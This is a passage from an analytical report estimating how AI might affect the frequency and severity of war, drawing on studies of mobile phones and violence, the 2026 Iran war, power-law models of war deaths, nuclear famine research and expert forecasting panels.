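Access to chatbots varies too. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it did not offer it in China, Russia or Iran. But some people there got around the restriction, and these countries differ from the rest of the world in many ways that affect war. Comparing regions within a country would be better. *Mobile phone access and insurgent violence*, a study of Afghanistan, uses terrain to predict where phone signals reach, so that its measure of coverage does not depend on where companies felt safe enough to build. Terrain could similarly predict who can reach a chatbot, but it would also predict who can reach the rest of the internet.

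Export controls on AI chips start on a known date, so they could show what happens when a country suddenly gets less computing power than it would have bought. However, the United States imposes them on countries it regards as rivals, and the controls themselves can worsen relations. If disputes with China increased after new controls, the cause could be the loss of chips, China's anger at losing them, or the rivalry that led to the controls. Smuggling would make the comparison even less clear.

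Accidental outages probably offer the best chance to measure AI's effect on conflict. If a damaged undersea cable or a failed data centre cut some armies or regions off from AI for reasons unrelated to politics, researchers could compare them with similar ones that stayed connected. Such outages tend to be brief, though, so researchers would learn little about effects that take years to build up.

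### Mobile phones in Africa and Iraq

Studies of mobile phones show that even good data on a new technology can produce opposite answers. In *Technology and Collective Action*, Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) divided Africa into 10,674 squares, each about 55 km across, and compared phone coverage in 2007 with deadly political violence in 2008, which occurred in 3.3% of the squares. Phones make it easier for rebels to coordinate attacks over long distances and to make sure that their members do their share.

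In an otherwise average square without coverage, the chance of violence was about 1%. Coverage added half a percentage point in the basic model, and up to three points in models that allowed for differences between countries. The basic result became statistically insignificant after adjusting for violence in neighbouring squares, but the other models' results held up.

They also used the quality of each country's business regulation as an instrument for coverage, since better regulation attracts phone companies. This raised the estimated effect to 29 percentage points, more than ten times the estimate from a comparable model without the instrument. An effect that large is hard to believe when only 3.3% of squares had any violence. Regulation varies between countries but not between squares within a country, so the instrument may have picked up other differences between well-regulated and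 badly regulated countries.

Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, found the opposite effect in Iraq. They combined records of 168,730 attacks between 2004 and 2009 with the locations and activation dates of 2,416 phone towers. In their strictest model, a monthly increase of 1.8 towers in a district (one standard deviation) led to about 10% fewer attacks the next month. That estimate is only 1.7 standard errors from zero, so it isn't very strong evidence by itself.

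The comparison of individual towers is more convincing. Attacks fell by about 40% around towers that brought coverage to new areas, relative to towers that only added capacity where phones already worked. If companies had simply built towers wherever violence was about to decline, attacks should have fallen about as much around both kinds. Attacks also fell faster in a ring around the newly covered areas, which suggests that insurgents hadn't just moved to neighboring areas.

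The timing of construction was also close to random. Companies chose areas for expansion once a year on commercial grounds, but disputes over land ownership and unpredictable officials determined when each tower went up. Shapiro and Weidmann found no consistent sign that violence delayed construction. Researchers rarely know this much about why a government adopted an AI system when it did.

Insurgents in Iraq used phones to set off roadside bombs, but phones also let civilians report insurgents in secret. Bomb attacks clearly fell in areas that gained phone coverage, and the overall reduction in attacks was largest in Sunni districts, where informers had been in the greatest danger. Shapiro and Weidmann conclude that tips from civilians were probably the main reason.

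They offer two explanations for the difference from Africa. Many African governments lacked the means to act on tips, so phones may have helped rebels there more than they helped the state. Phones could also have made violence more likely to be reported. UCDP relies partly on news reports, and an attack in a village without phones may never reach a newspaper. Reports also tend to name the nearest city, where phone companies build first, so some attacks outside phone coverage may be recorded as happening inside it.

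Pierskalla and Hollenbach anticipated that some events would go unreported, so they counted only fatal ones, which are harder to miss. They also found that phone coverage had a weaker effect far from capital cities, where poor reporting should have made the effect look stronger. Shapiro and Weidmann accept that reporting is unlikely to explain the whole result, but think the true effect is probably much smaller than the published one. Their own data on attacks in Iraq came from soldiers' reports, so if phones helped soldiers learn about more attacks, the real decline was larger than the measured one.

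AI could distort conflict data in the same way. Software that translates local news or scans satellite images may help researchers find deaths they would have missed, and some small conflicts would then pass the threshold of 25 deaths. The number of recorded conflicts would rise as AI spread, even if fighting stayed the same.

The phone studies also suggest that AI's effect may vary with circumstances. *Liberation Technology*, which covers Africa from 1998 to 2012, found that phones increased protest during economic downturns, when people had more to protest about. Facial recognition seems to have strengthened the Chinese state against protesters, but a poorly organised government might gain less from AI than the rebels it is fighting. An average over both cases could be close to zero because the effects would offset each other.

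### Starting a war and fighting one

Both phone studies measured where and how often people fought, mostly in conflicts that were already under way, so they provide little evidence on whether phones start wars. The Joint Research Centre makes the same distinction for climate, where the evidence of an effect on the course of fighting is more consistent than that of an effect on its outbreak.

Research on AI is following a similar pattern. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, studied how people make decisions with a close replica of a military AI targeting system. This could help explain mistakes during a war, but people choose targets only after a government has decided to fight or is seriously considering it.

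RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, models a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the attacker's chances, reducing its economic costs or increasing the political benefits of fighting. It also tests whether robotic weapons would make Russians more willing to support a military intervention, and finds no significant effect. The model includes no data on when real wars began, so it can't show how often autonomous weapons encourage an attack.

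Drones illustrate how hard it is to separate the two effects. Schwartz and colleagues argue that cheap drones encourage rebellions, make it safer for foreign governments to intervene, and prolong wars by making surprise attacks difficult. They cite Ukraine as an example of a stalemate, but note that drones helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenia quickly. In the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, M23 rebels captured two major cities in early 2025 with the help of Rwandan drone strikes, after an earlier rebellion without air support had failed. Rwanda also gave them other support, so it isn't clear how much the drones mattered.

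If drones mainly prolong wars, they will increase the number of active conflicts and the number of deaths without causing any new wars. An estimator who takes the rise in active conflicts to mean that wars start more often, and then adds AI's effect on deaths, will count the same harm twice.

### The 2026 Iran war

The war the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a useful test, because AI clearly played some part in it. TRENDS Research's think-tank paper *Beyond Missile Deterrence* (March 2026) treats the three countries' confrontation as an example of how AI is changing regional conflict and the balance of power.

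Much of the reporting concerns Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps the US military find and select targets. *Newsweek* reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

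The companies involved have not confirmed that AI was responsible. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Both companies have an interest in avoiding blame, but the officials who spoke to reporters may also have an interest in blaming software, since doing so can protect the people who approved the target.

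Even a full investigation might not give a simple answer. If the intelligence was out of date, officers without AI could have chosen the same building, but AI might still have contributed by speeding up the campaign. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, although many teams work at once and may have prepared targets in advance. Suppose officers without AI would have struck 300 targets and made one serious mistake per 500, while officers with AI struck 1,000 and made one per 1,000. AI would have halved the error rate but raised the expected number of mistakes from 0.6 to 1. Whether AI made the war deadlier overall would also depend on whether the faster campaign shortened it.

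None of this shows whether AI made the war more likely. Israel and Iran had already fought in 2025, and both Israel and the United States had been hostile to Iran for decades before Maven existed. But leaders who expected AI to deliver a quick and easy victory might have been more willing to attack, as in the RAND model. The number of targets struck isn't evidence either way, because it would be the same whether Maven had influenced the decision to go to war or the military had just used its best available system once the decision was made.

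Records from before 28 February could show whether AI affected the decision to attack. Planners may have told leaders how many targets they could strike with and without Maven, and leaders may have said whether the difference mattered to them. If leaders would have attacked anyway, AI affected only how the war was fought. If they postponed the attack until Maven was ready, AI changed when the war began, and perhaps whether it happened. Governments often keep such records secret for decades.

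## How often does conflict become a catastrophe?

Even if AI causes extra wars, nearly all wars end far below the threshold for catastrophe. The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity, and no later war has come close, so anyone estimating how often a war kills more than 10% has to extrapolate.

Research on climate and conflict helps little here because most of it concerns civil wars, which tend to stay smaller than wars between states. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compared battle deaths from year to year in wars between 1946 and 2008. The median civil war killed 684 people in battle, while the median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900.

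In any additional year of fighting, a war has about a 10% chance of becoming roughly twice as deadly and a 1% chance of becoming ten or more times as deadly. Falls of the same size are about as common, but the rises add more deaths than the falls remove. If a war that kills 10,000 people a year is equally likely to grow or shrink tenfold, the expected death toll for the next year is 50,500. Civil wars that kill more than about 500 people a year tend to become less deadly. Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in large wars between states, but they had data from only 18 of them.

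One model reproduces the historical sizes of interstate wars if the intensity of fighting changes twice as often as in civil wars. It was chosen from several versions because it fitted, so this is only a possible explanation. If it is right, AI that speeds up warfare could make very large wars more common, because each war would have more chances to escalate before anyone stopped it.

### From ten million deaths to 800 million

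War sizes have a heavy tail, meaning a few wars are far larger than the typical one. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) restates his 2018 analysis of 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and each killed at least 1,000 people in battle. The Second World War killed 16.6 million in battle, about 2,100 times the median.

Wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law, in which the probability of a war of size $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. Clauset estimates $\alpha$ at 1.53, with a standard error of 0.07. The chance that a war reaches at least size $x$ then falls as

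$P(X \geq x) \propto x^{-(\alpha - 1)}$

A war ten times as large is only about 3.4 times as rare. To show how strange this is, Clauset notes that if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, about 180 million of them would be 17 cm tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

The threshold of 800 million deaths is 80 times 10 million. With an exponent of 1.53, about 10% ($80^{-0.53}$) of wars that kill 10 million people would go on to kill 800 million. With an exponent of 1.7, about 5% would. Two standard errors either side of Clauset's estimate give a range from 5% to 18%.

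The curve also implies that about 1.1% of interstate wars kill at least 10 million people in battle. A new war has begun every 1.91 years on average, or about 52 per century. If 10% of the wars that kill 10 million go on to kill 800 million, we would expect 52 × 0.011 × 0.10, or about 0.06 catastrophic wars per century. That is roughly a 6% chance per century, or 3% if only 5% go on to kill that many. Clauset's own calculation is similar. According to the magazine Nautilus, he estimated a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, with a 5% chance that it would come within 400 years and a 95% chance within 11,000.

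### Why the extrapolation is unreliable

Only one of the 95 wars killed more than 10 million people in battle, so the data end almost exactly where the extrapolation begins. Other heavy-tailed curves fit the observed wars about as well but fall much faster beyond the observed range.

The estimate should also use total deaths instead of battle deaths. The Second World War killed about 75 million people, 4.5 times the number who died in battle. At that ratio, a war with about 180 million battle deaths would kill 800 million people, and the share of 10-million-death wars that become catastrophes would rise from 10% to 22%. But the ratio varies greatly between wars, and a nuclear war might kill almost no soldiers in battle.

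A power law also has no upper limit. On Clauset's curve, about 29% of the wars that killed 800 million people would kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found a way to deal with this. They collected 565 conflicts since AD 1, including civilian deaths where historians had counted them, and scaled each death toll to today's population. They then transformed each toll $y$ into

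$\varphi(y) = L - H \ln\left(\dfrac{H - y}{H - L}\right)$

where $H$ is the world's population, then 7.2 billion, and $L$ is the smallest conflict they included in the fit, at 145,000 deaths. The formula barely changes small numbers but turns the death of everyone into infinity. This let them fit an unlimited curve and then convert the results back into possible death tolls. The average conflict above 145,000 deaths came out at 37 million, about twice the average in their records, because the largest possible wars hadn't happened yet.

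The population limit greatly affects estimates of extinction but matters very little at the 10% threshold, where the formula converts 720 million deaths to about 759 million. On Cirillo and Taleb's curve, about 7% of conflicts that kill the equivalent of 10 million people today would kill a tenth of humanity. This is between the 5% and 10% from the simpler calculation. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both datasets include the world wars.

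The older cases are doubtful as well. Relative to population, the deadliest conflict in their records is China's Three Kingdoms period, which they think killed 19% of humanity. It lasted for decades, so it would not count as a catastrophe under a five-year limit. They include a central estimate of 13 million deaths for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, but warn that the true figure could be ten times smaller. Historians relied on tax records, and the recorded population may have fallen partly because the rebellion left fewer officials to count people.

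Nuclear weapons are the biggest problem for the extrapolation. Clauset said in Pacific Standard's *War May Be Closer Than We Think* that they had evidently not changed how often wars start or how large they get. But his data contain no war in which two states used nuclear weapons against each other, so they can't show how large such a war would be. Nuclear weapons could also make medium-sized wars rarer and enormous ones more common than a power law predicts, if fear of them stops most crises early and the rest escalate to a full nuclear exchange.

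### Has war declined?

All these calculations assume wars are as frequent and as likely to escalate as they were in the past. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war has declined, especially since 1945. Possible reasons include nuclear deterrence, trade, the spread of democracy and international institutions.

Clauset tested whether the peace since 1945 was unusual. He defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the top quarter of wars. One began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, but only every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. In simulations where the risk never changed, 62% of the histories contained a period at least as peaceful. If large wars continued at the slower rate, the difference would not become statistically significant until about 100 years after 2003.

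The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was more pessimistic. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he found no long-term decline in how often wars start or how deadly they become, apart from a drop in new conflicts at the end of the Cold War. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he estimated a 13% chance per century of a war whose battle deaths exceed 1% of the world's population. Using Clauset's exponent to raise that threshold to 10% of the population gives a chance of about 4%. This isn't independent of Clauset's estimate, because Braumoeller used data from the same source.

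Pinker replied in National Geographic that Braumoeller had treated minor clashes and major invasions as similarly likely to escalate. Firing cruise missiles into Sudan, as the United States did in 1998, was much less likely to lead to a large war than invading Iraq in 2003. This is a good objection to using one severity figure for every conflict.

Cirillo and Taleb argue that the peace since 1945 is too short to support Pinker's claim that violence has declined. In their records, conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied widely, so sixty years without one is unremarkable. They accept that their data are not evidence against a decline either.

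That last point also applies to Clauset and Braumoeller, because failing to detect a decline in such rare events is weak evidence that the risk stayed the same. A reviewer at the Peace Research Institute Oslo found Braumoeller fairly convincing on how often conflicts start, but found his argument "weak and confused" when he claimed that the distribution of war sizes had not changed. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) used methods designed for heavy-tailed data and did find changes, including some around the world wars and another in the late twentieth century.

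Part of the dispute is about units. Pinker measures deaths relative to population, which makes ancient wars look worse, while Clauset uses the number of deaths because he sees little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. The choice matters here because this report defines a catastrophe by the share of humanity killed. If the absolute sizes of wars follow a fixed distribution, population growth since 1945 has roughly halved the chance that a given war will kill 10% of people.

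For great power wars alone, the long peace is somewhat better evidence. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* counts about two such wars per century over the past 500 years, or a 2% chance each year. At that rate, there was only a 20% chance of going 80 years without one. If you initially thought it equally likely that the annual risk had stayed at 2% or fallen to 0.4% after 1945, 80 years of peace should raise your confidence in the lower risk to about 79%. Averaging the two risks, weighted by your updated confidence in each, gives a 0.74% chance of war per year.

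The calculation assumes that each year is independent. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* instead finds that the gaps between conflicts from 1816 to 2014 follow a power law, with many short gaps and a few very long ones. Under this pattern, a long peace is less surprising and weaker evidence that anything has changed. There is still a reasonable case that great power wars have become less frequent, but very little evidence about how severe the next one would be.

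### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the chance of nuclear war were $p$ every year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be $(1-p)^{81}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the record doesn't make very surprising:

$p \approx \dfrac{3}{81} \approx 3.7\% \text{ per year}$

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It gives a 95% upper bound, not a best guess. A constant risk of 3.7% a year would make nuclear war about 98% likely within a century. A risk of 0.1% a year would make it about 10% likely, and the record is compatible with that too. Eighty-one years without nuclear war are only about twice as likely at 0.1% a year as at 1%.

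The record is even less informative about AI. If AI changed the risk when language models came into wide use about four years ago, we have only four years without nuclear war under the new conditions, which is too few to rule out an annual risk as high as 53%. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, but a lower estimate has to be based on other evidence.

Near misses seem to offer more data. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, an American U-2 reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace after a navigation error. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters armed with nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The U-2 pilot turned back before the fighters met.

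To turn this into a probability, we would need to know how likely it was that the fighters would meet, that the Americans would use a nuclear weapon, and that leaders would respond with a wider attack. Small disagreements about such numbers can greatly change the total risk over many incidents. If there were 20 near misses, the total risk of nuclear war was about 18% if each had a 1% chance of causing one, and about 88% if each had a 10% chance.

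The number of near misses is uncertain too. Governments keep many incidents secret, and historians disagree about how serious an incident must be to count. Several false alarms in one tense month may all reflect the same crisis. A false alarm that an officer correctly dismisses can also be evidence that the safeguards work. 80,000 Hours reports that technical false alarms have become less common as monitoring systems have improved. However, officers may trust the remaining alarms more.

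### Famine after nuclear war

A nuclear war could kill tens of millions of people within hours, and many more in the following months. To kill more than 800 million, it would probably have to cause a famine far beyond the countries that fought. Burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, and harvests would fail.

Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) combined models of the climate, crops, fisheries and livestock. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. If they are right, the death toll from even a regional war could be more than double the 10% threshold.

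The main dispute is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from an exchange of 100 small nuclear weapons and found that most of the soot would stay lower down, with little effect on the global climate. Robock and other critics replied that the simulated area, based on a suburb of Atlanta, contained too little fuel to represent a dense city. Later modelling at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also found that the result depends heavily on the amount of fuel. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the US National Academies reviewed the steps from the first fires to the effects on society and found major uncertainties throughout.

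How people respond matters as much as the soot. Governments could feed people with crops they now give to animals, ration food and plant hardier crops. They could also ban exports, which would starve countries that import most of their food. The two laboratories' results are a good reason to doubt the highest estimates for a small war, but they are much weaker evidence that a war with thousands of weapons would spare the rest of the world.

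This dispute alone could change an estimate of severity severalfold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a great power war has a 10% chance of leading to a large nuclear exchange. If such an exchange has an 80% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, mostly through famine, the war's severity is 8%. If that chance is 20%, the severity is 2%.

### How war makes other dangers worse

War can also contribute to a catastrophe years later by making governments less able or willing to deal with other threats. 80,000 Hours reports that the Russian delegation hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. In the same year, China withdrew from climate talks with the United States because of tensions over Taiwan.

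Hostility between states can be enough to cause a catastrophe, even without a war. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but continued to develop such weapons for decades, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. Rival states racing to build advanced AI might similarly refuse to share what they learn about dangerous failures.

These examples show that conflict can disrupt cooperation, but not how much the disruption adds to the risk. Rivals sometimes cooperate when both benefit, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War to eradicate smallpox. And a treaty that a war prevented might have achieved little anyway. To estimate the added risk, we would need to know how much safer cooperation would have made the world.

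Ord's estimate for great power war depends mostly on this slower path. He thinks such war, including the fear of it, adds about 1.7 percentage points to existential risk over the century. But he puts the direct existential risk from nuclear war at only about 0.1%, so most of the 1.7 points must come from other dangers. He puts the risk at about 10% from AI and about 3.3% from engineered pandemics. If a century without great power war or the threat of it reduced each of these by an eighth, their total would fall by about 1.7 points. Ord doesn't derive his figure this way, but the calculation shows how large an effect on cooperation and safety he would need to assume.

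*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that the numbers in *The Precipice* are meant to show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability". If his figure for great power war were off by a factor of three in either direction, it could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 5 percentage points. 80,000 Hours estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance of existential catastrophe caused directly by war over the next century, which excludes war's slower, indirect effects.

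Both figures are for existential catastrophe, so neither can stand in for the chance that a war kills 10% of humanity.

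## What risk do forecasters attribute to AI?

Because the historical record is thin, some researchers have instead asked people to estimate the probabilities. The most relevant survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, members of the public, and "superforecasters" (people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments). The ninth wave of questions covered catastrophe, after earlier waves on robotics, the economy, and security and geopolitics.

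### The 2026 panel

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Members answered for two versions of the near future. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), published that September, adds the experts' answers when they made no assumption about progress. These are the median experts' probabilities of an AI-related catastrophe:

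| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the median was 10% with no assumption and 15% given rapid progress.

The forecast risk under rapid AI progress is more than twelve times the risk under slow progress by 2030, and roughly five times by 2050 and 2100. The institute's description of the gap as roughly fivefold fits only the later dates. The narrowing makes sense because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, and a world where AI is still a modest assistant in 2030 could have superintelligence by 2045. The 2% under slow progress therefore allows for powerful AI later in the century, so it is not the risk in a century of weak AI or no AI. Subtracting it from the 10% under rapid progress would compare an early arrival of powerful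 AI with a later one.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the harm would ever reach a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that a smaller AI-driven disaster will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The public's median was 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and military systems were the next most common answer.

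Other estimates are much higher, some because they use a lower threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of Noetel's expert survey, reports a greater than 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk. In that survey, a catastrophe could be a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, so one very bad financial crash would qualify.

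### Would a war count as AI-related?

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the outcome its panel forecast both as "AI-related" and as "directly caused by AI". A nuclear war between the United States and China would fit only the first description if they fought because each feared the other's lead in AI, but no AI system made or recommended any of the decisions. For its newer forecasts, the institute asks AI models about catastrophes in which AI was the "proximate cause", which would also exclude such a war.

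The panel's members seem to have used different criteria for attributing risk to AI. Those who attributed most of the total risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who attributed less to AI treated the other main routes as substantial risks in their own right.

Two forecasters could therefore agree about the future and still give different estimates of AI risk. Suppose both think there is a 6% chance of a catastrophe that AI causes directly, a 4% chance of one caused by a war that AI helped bring about, and a 5% chance of one unrelated to AI. One forecaster counts only direct harm and reports an AI risk of 6%, or 40% of the total risk. The other also counts the wars and reports 10%, or 67% of the total.

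The institute calculated each respondent's ratio of AI risk to total risk, and the median was 67% given rapid progress and about 30% given slow progress. Even on the broad reading, this ratio isn't an attributable fraction, because some AI-related wars, such as one over Taiwan, would happen even without AI.

Forecasters don't have to classify causes if they estimate the risk of catastrophe from any cause twice, once assuming slow AI progress and once assuming rapid progress. The difference between the two estimates would include wars that faster AI provokes or prevents, but also its effects on pandemics, accidents and every other source of risk. The institute's summary gives the total for rapid progress (15%) but not for slow progress.

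According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after readers objected to how it had presented a question that asked members of this panel to predict other people's judgements. Someone who expects 30% of a panel to call AI progress rapid hasn't given a 30% chance that it will be rapid, and may even be certain that those 30% will be wrong.

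### Forecasts of democratic backsliding

The same wave included one question about political instability, which asked how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company that grades political systems, currently classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. With no assumption about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster expected that number to stay about the same. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more. The Forecasting Research Institute describes four or more as two of today's eight largest democracies (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) becoming authoritarian.

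Forecasters who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid AI progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. This is the route from AI to concentrated power described earlier, and experts take it seriously.

AI's contribution is the difference between the 25% and the chance of the same outcome if AI progresses slowly. A forecaster who thinks two newly authoritarian states is the most likely number under slow progress could still give a 15% or 20% chance of four or more. The increase due to AI would then be 5 or 10 points. To estimate how much this raises the risk of catastrophe, we would also need to know how much more often these states would fight, and no one asked the panel about that.

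### The nuclear study

The best forecasts of war itself come from Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a joint project of the institute and the Open Nuclear Network. They surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters on the chance that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045:

| Group | Median | Middle half of answers |
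|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public (401 people) | 10% | 1% to 35% |

Ten million deaths is about an eightieth of the threshold for a catastrophe. In the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters estimated the probability of the larger event, in which nuclear weapons reduce the human population by at least 10%. The median estimate by 2050 was 3.4% among 12 experts and about 1.8% among 88 superforecasters. The 2022 superforecasters therefore gave the far larger disaster a higher probability than the 2024 superforecasters gave the smaller one. The two groups differed, and the 2022 forecasts covered about 28 years while the 2024 forecasts covered about 21. But people also tend to give similar answers for disasters of very different sizes, which is a reason not to take either number too literally.

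Participants in the nuclear study also said how their forecast would change if they learned that certain events would happen by 2030. Fighting between Russia and the United States that killed more than 500 people in a year would roughly triple it. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which the median expert gave a 25% chance, would roughly double it. The median forecast didn't change if submarines carrying nuclear missiles became easier to detect, which is the main danger in the earlier account of AI and hidden missiles. Many individuals did expect an effect, but they disagreed about whether it would raise or lower the risk.

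A second survey covered AI directly. Participants considered a policy under which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) would jointly develop a way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command systems and would stop using high-risk models there. The median expert thought this would reduce the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. No one thought the policy would increase the risk. Experts gave it a 20% chance of adoption, and superforecasters 9%.

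That 20% is the closest thing in these surveys to an expert estimate of AI's share of the risk of nuclear war. It could be too high, because five rival governments that design rules together may also learn to trust each other, a benefit that has little to do with AI. The experts also seem to have overestimated how much policies in general reduce the risk. They thought ratifying the treaty banning nuclear tests would reduce it by 10%, although a test ban does little to stop a war between countries that already have the weapons. But the policy leaves out the four other nuclear-armed states and every use of AI outside nuclear command, so the 20% could also be too low.

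### Asking for the risk with and without a capability

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the study of biological risk mentioned earlier, avoids vague questions about "AI" by asking about specific capabilities. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 top generalist forecasters, for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked for the same probability on the assumption that AI had achieved a particular test result by early 2026. There were 13 of these scenarios. The median experts' answers for two of them were:

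| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop users from tricking their models into helping, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 points that the influenza capability added. The question is similar to the pathway-blocking studies of rainfall and income, except that forecasters imagine the intervention instead of observing it.

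In a version for conflict, forecasters might estimate the chance of a great power war by 2036. They could then estimate it again assuming that AI lets one navy track 90% of its rival's missile submarines, and a third time assuming that the two governments have also agreed not to track them. Anyone could check later whether AI had made such tracking possible.

Most participants in the epidemic study expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. An expert who stood by their conditional forecast should then have raised their forecast for 2028 from 0.3% to about 1.5%. Some might instead have decided that the test was a worse guide to danger than they had thought. Asking them would show whether they still hold their conditional forecasts, which are of little use if experts abandon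 them once the condition is met.

### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

A conditional forecast is the probability someone would give an event if they knew that something else was true. It can be completely different from the effect of that other thing on the event, though readers can easily mistake it for that effect.

Suppose rivalry between the great powers is equally likely to be high or low. With high rivalry there is a 10% chance of war, and with low rivalry 2%. Rivalry also leads governments to invest in AI, so rapid progress has a 60% chance if rivalry is high and a 20% chance if it is low. AI itself has no effect on war. In 1,000 possible futures we would expect:

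| | Futures with rapid AI | Wars among them | Futures with slow AI | Wars among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High rivalry | 300 | 30 | 200 | 20 |
| Low rivalry | 100 | 2 | 400 | 8 |
| Total | 400 | 32 | 600 | 28 |
| Chance of war | | 8% | | 4.7% |

A perfectly informed forecaster would correctly put the chance of war at 8% given rapid AI and 4.7% given slow AI, even though rapid AI adds nothing to the risk. Rapid AI is a sign of rivalry, which causes the wars, so subtracting one forecast from the other would wrongly attribute 3.3 percentage points of risk to rapid AI.

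The same thing happens if conflict drives AI development. In Brandt and Segal's survey of foreign policy experts, 53% thought a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands, perhaps because both governments would invest more in AI and guard their advances more closely. A forecaster who agrees will expect the most advanced military AI in futures with a war, whether or not AI helped cause the war.

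The error can also make the risk from AI look too small. A war over Taiwan would probably cut off much of the world's supply of advanced chips and slow AI progress. Futures with slow AI would then include some extra wars, so comparing them with futures with rapid AI would understate any danger from rapid AI.

Williams and colleagues handled this problem differently for events and policies. For events, such as an invasion of Taiwan, they asked participants only how their forecasts would change if the event happened, and they warn in a footnote that the answers aren't causal effects. An arms-control agreement, for instance, might lower someone's forecast just because it shows that relations have improved. For policies, they told participants to ignore such clues and count only the policy's own effect. The 20% reduction from limiting AI in nuclear command is therefore meant to be a causal estimate,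 but the tripling after fighting between Russia and the United States is not.

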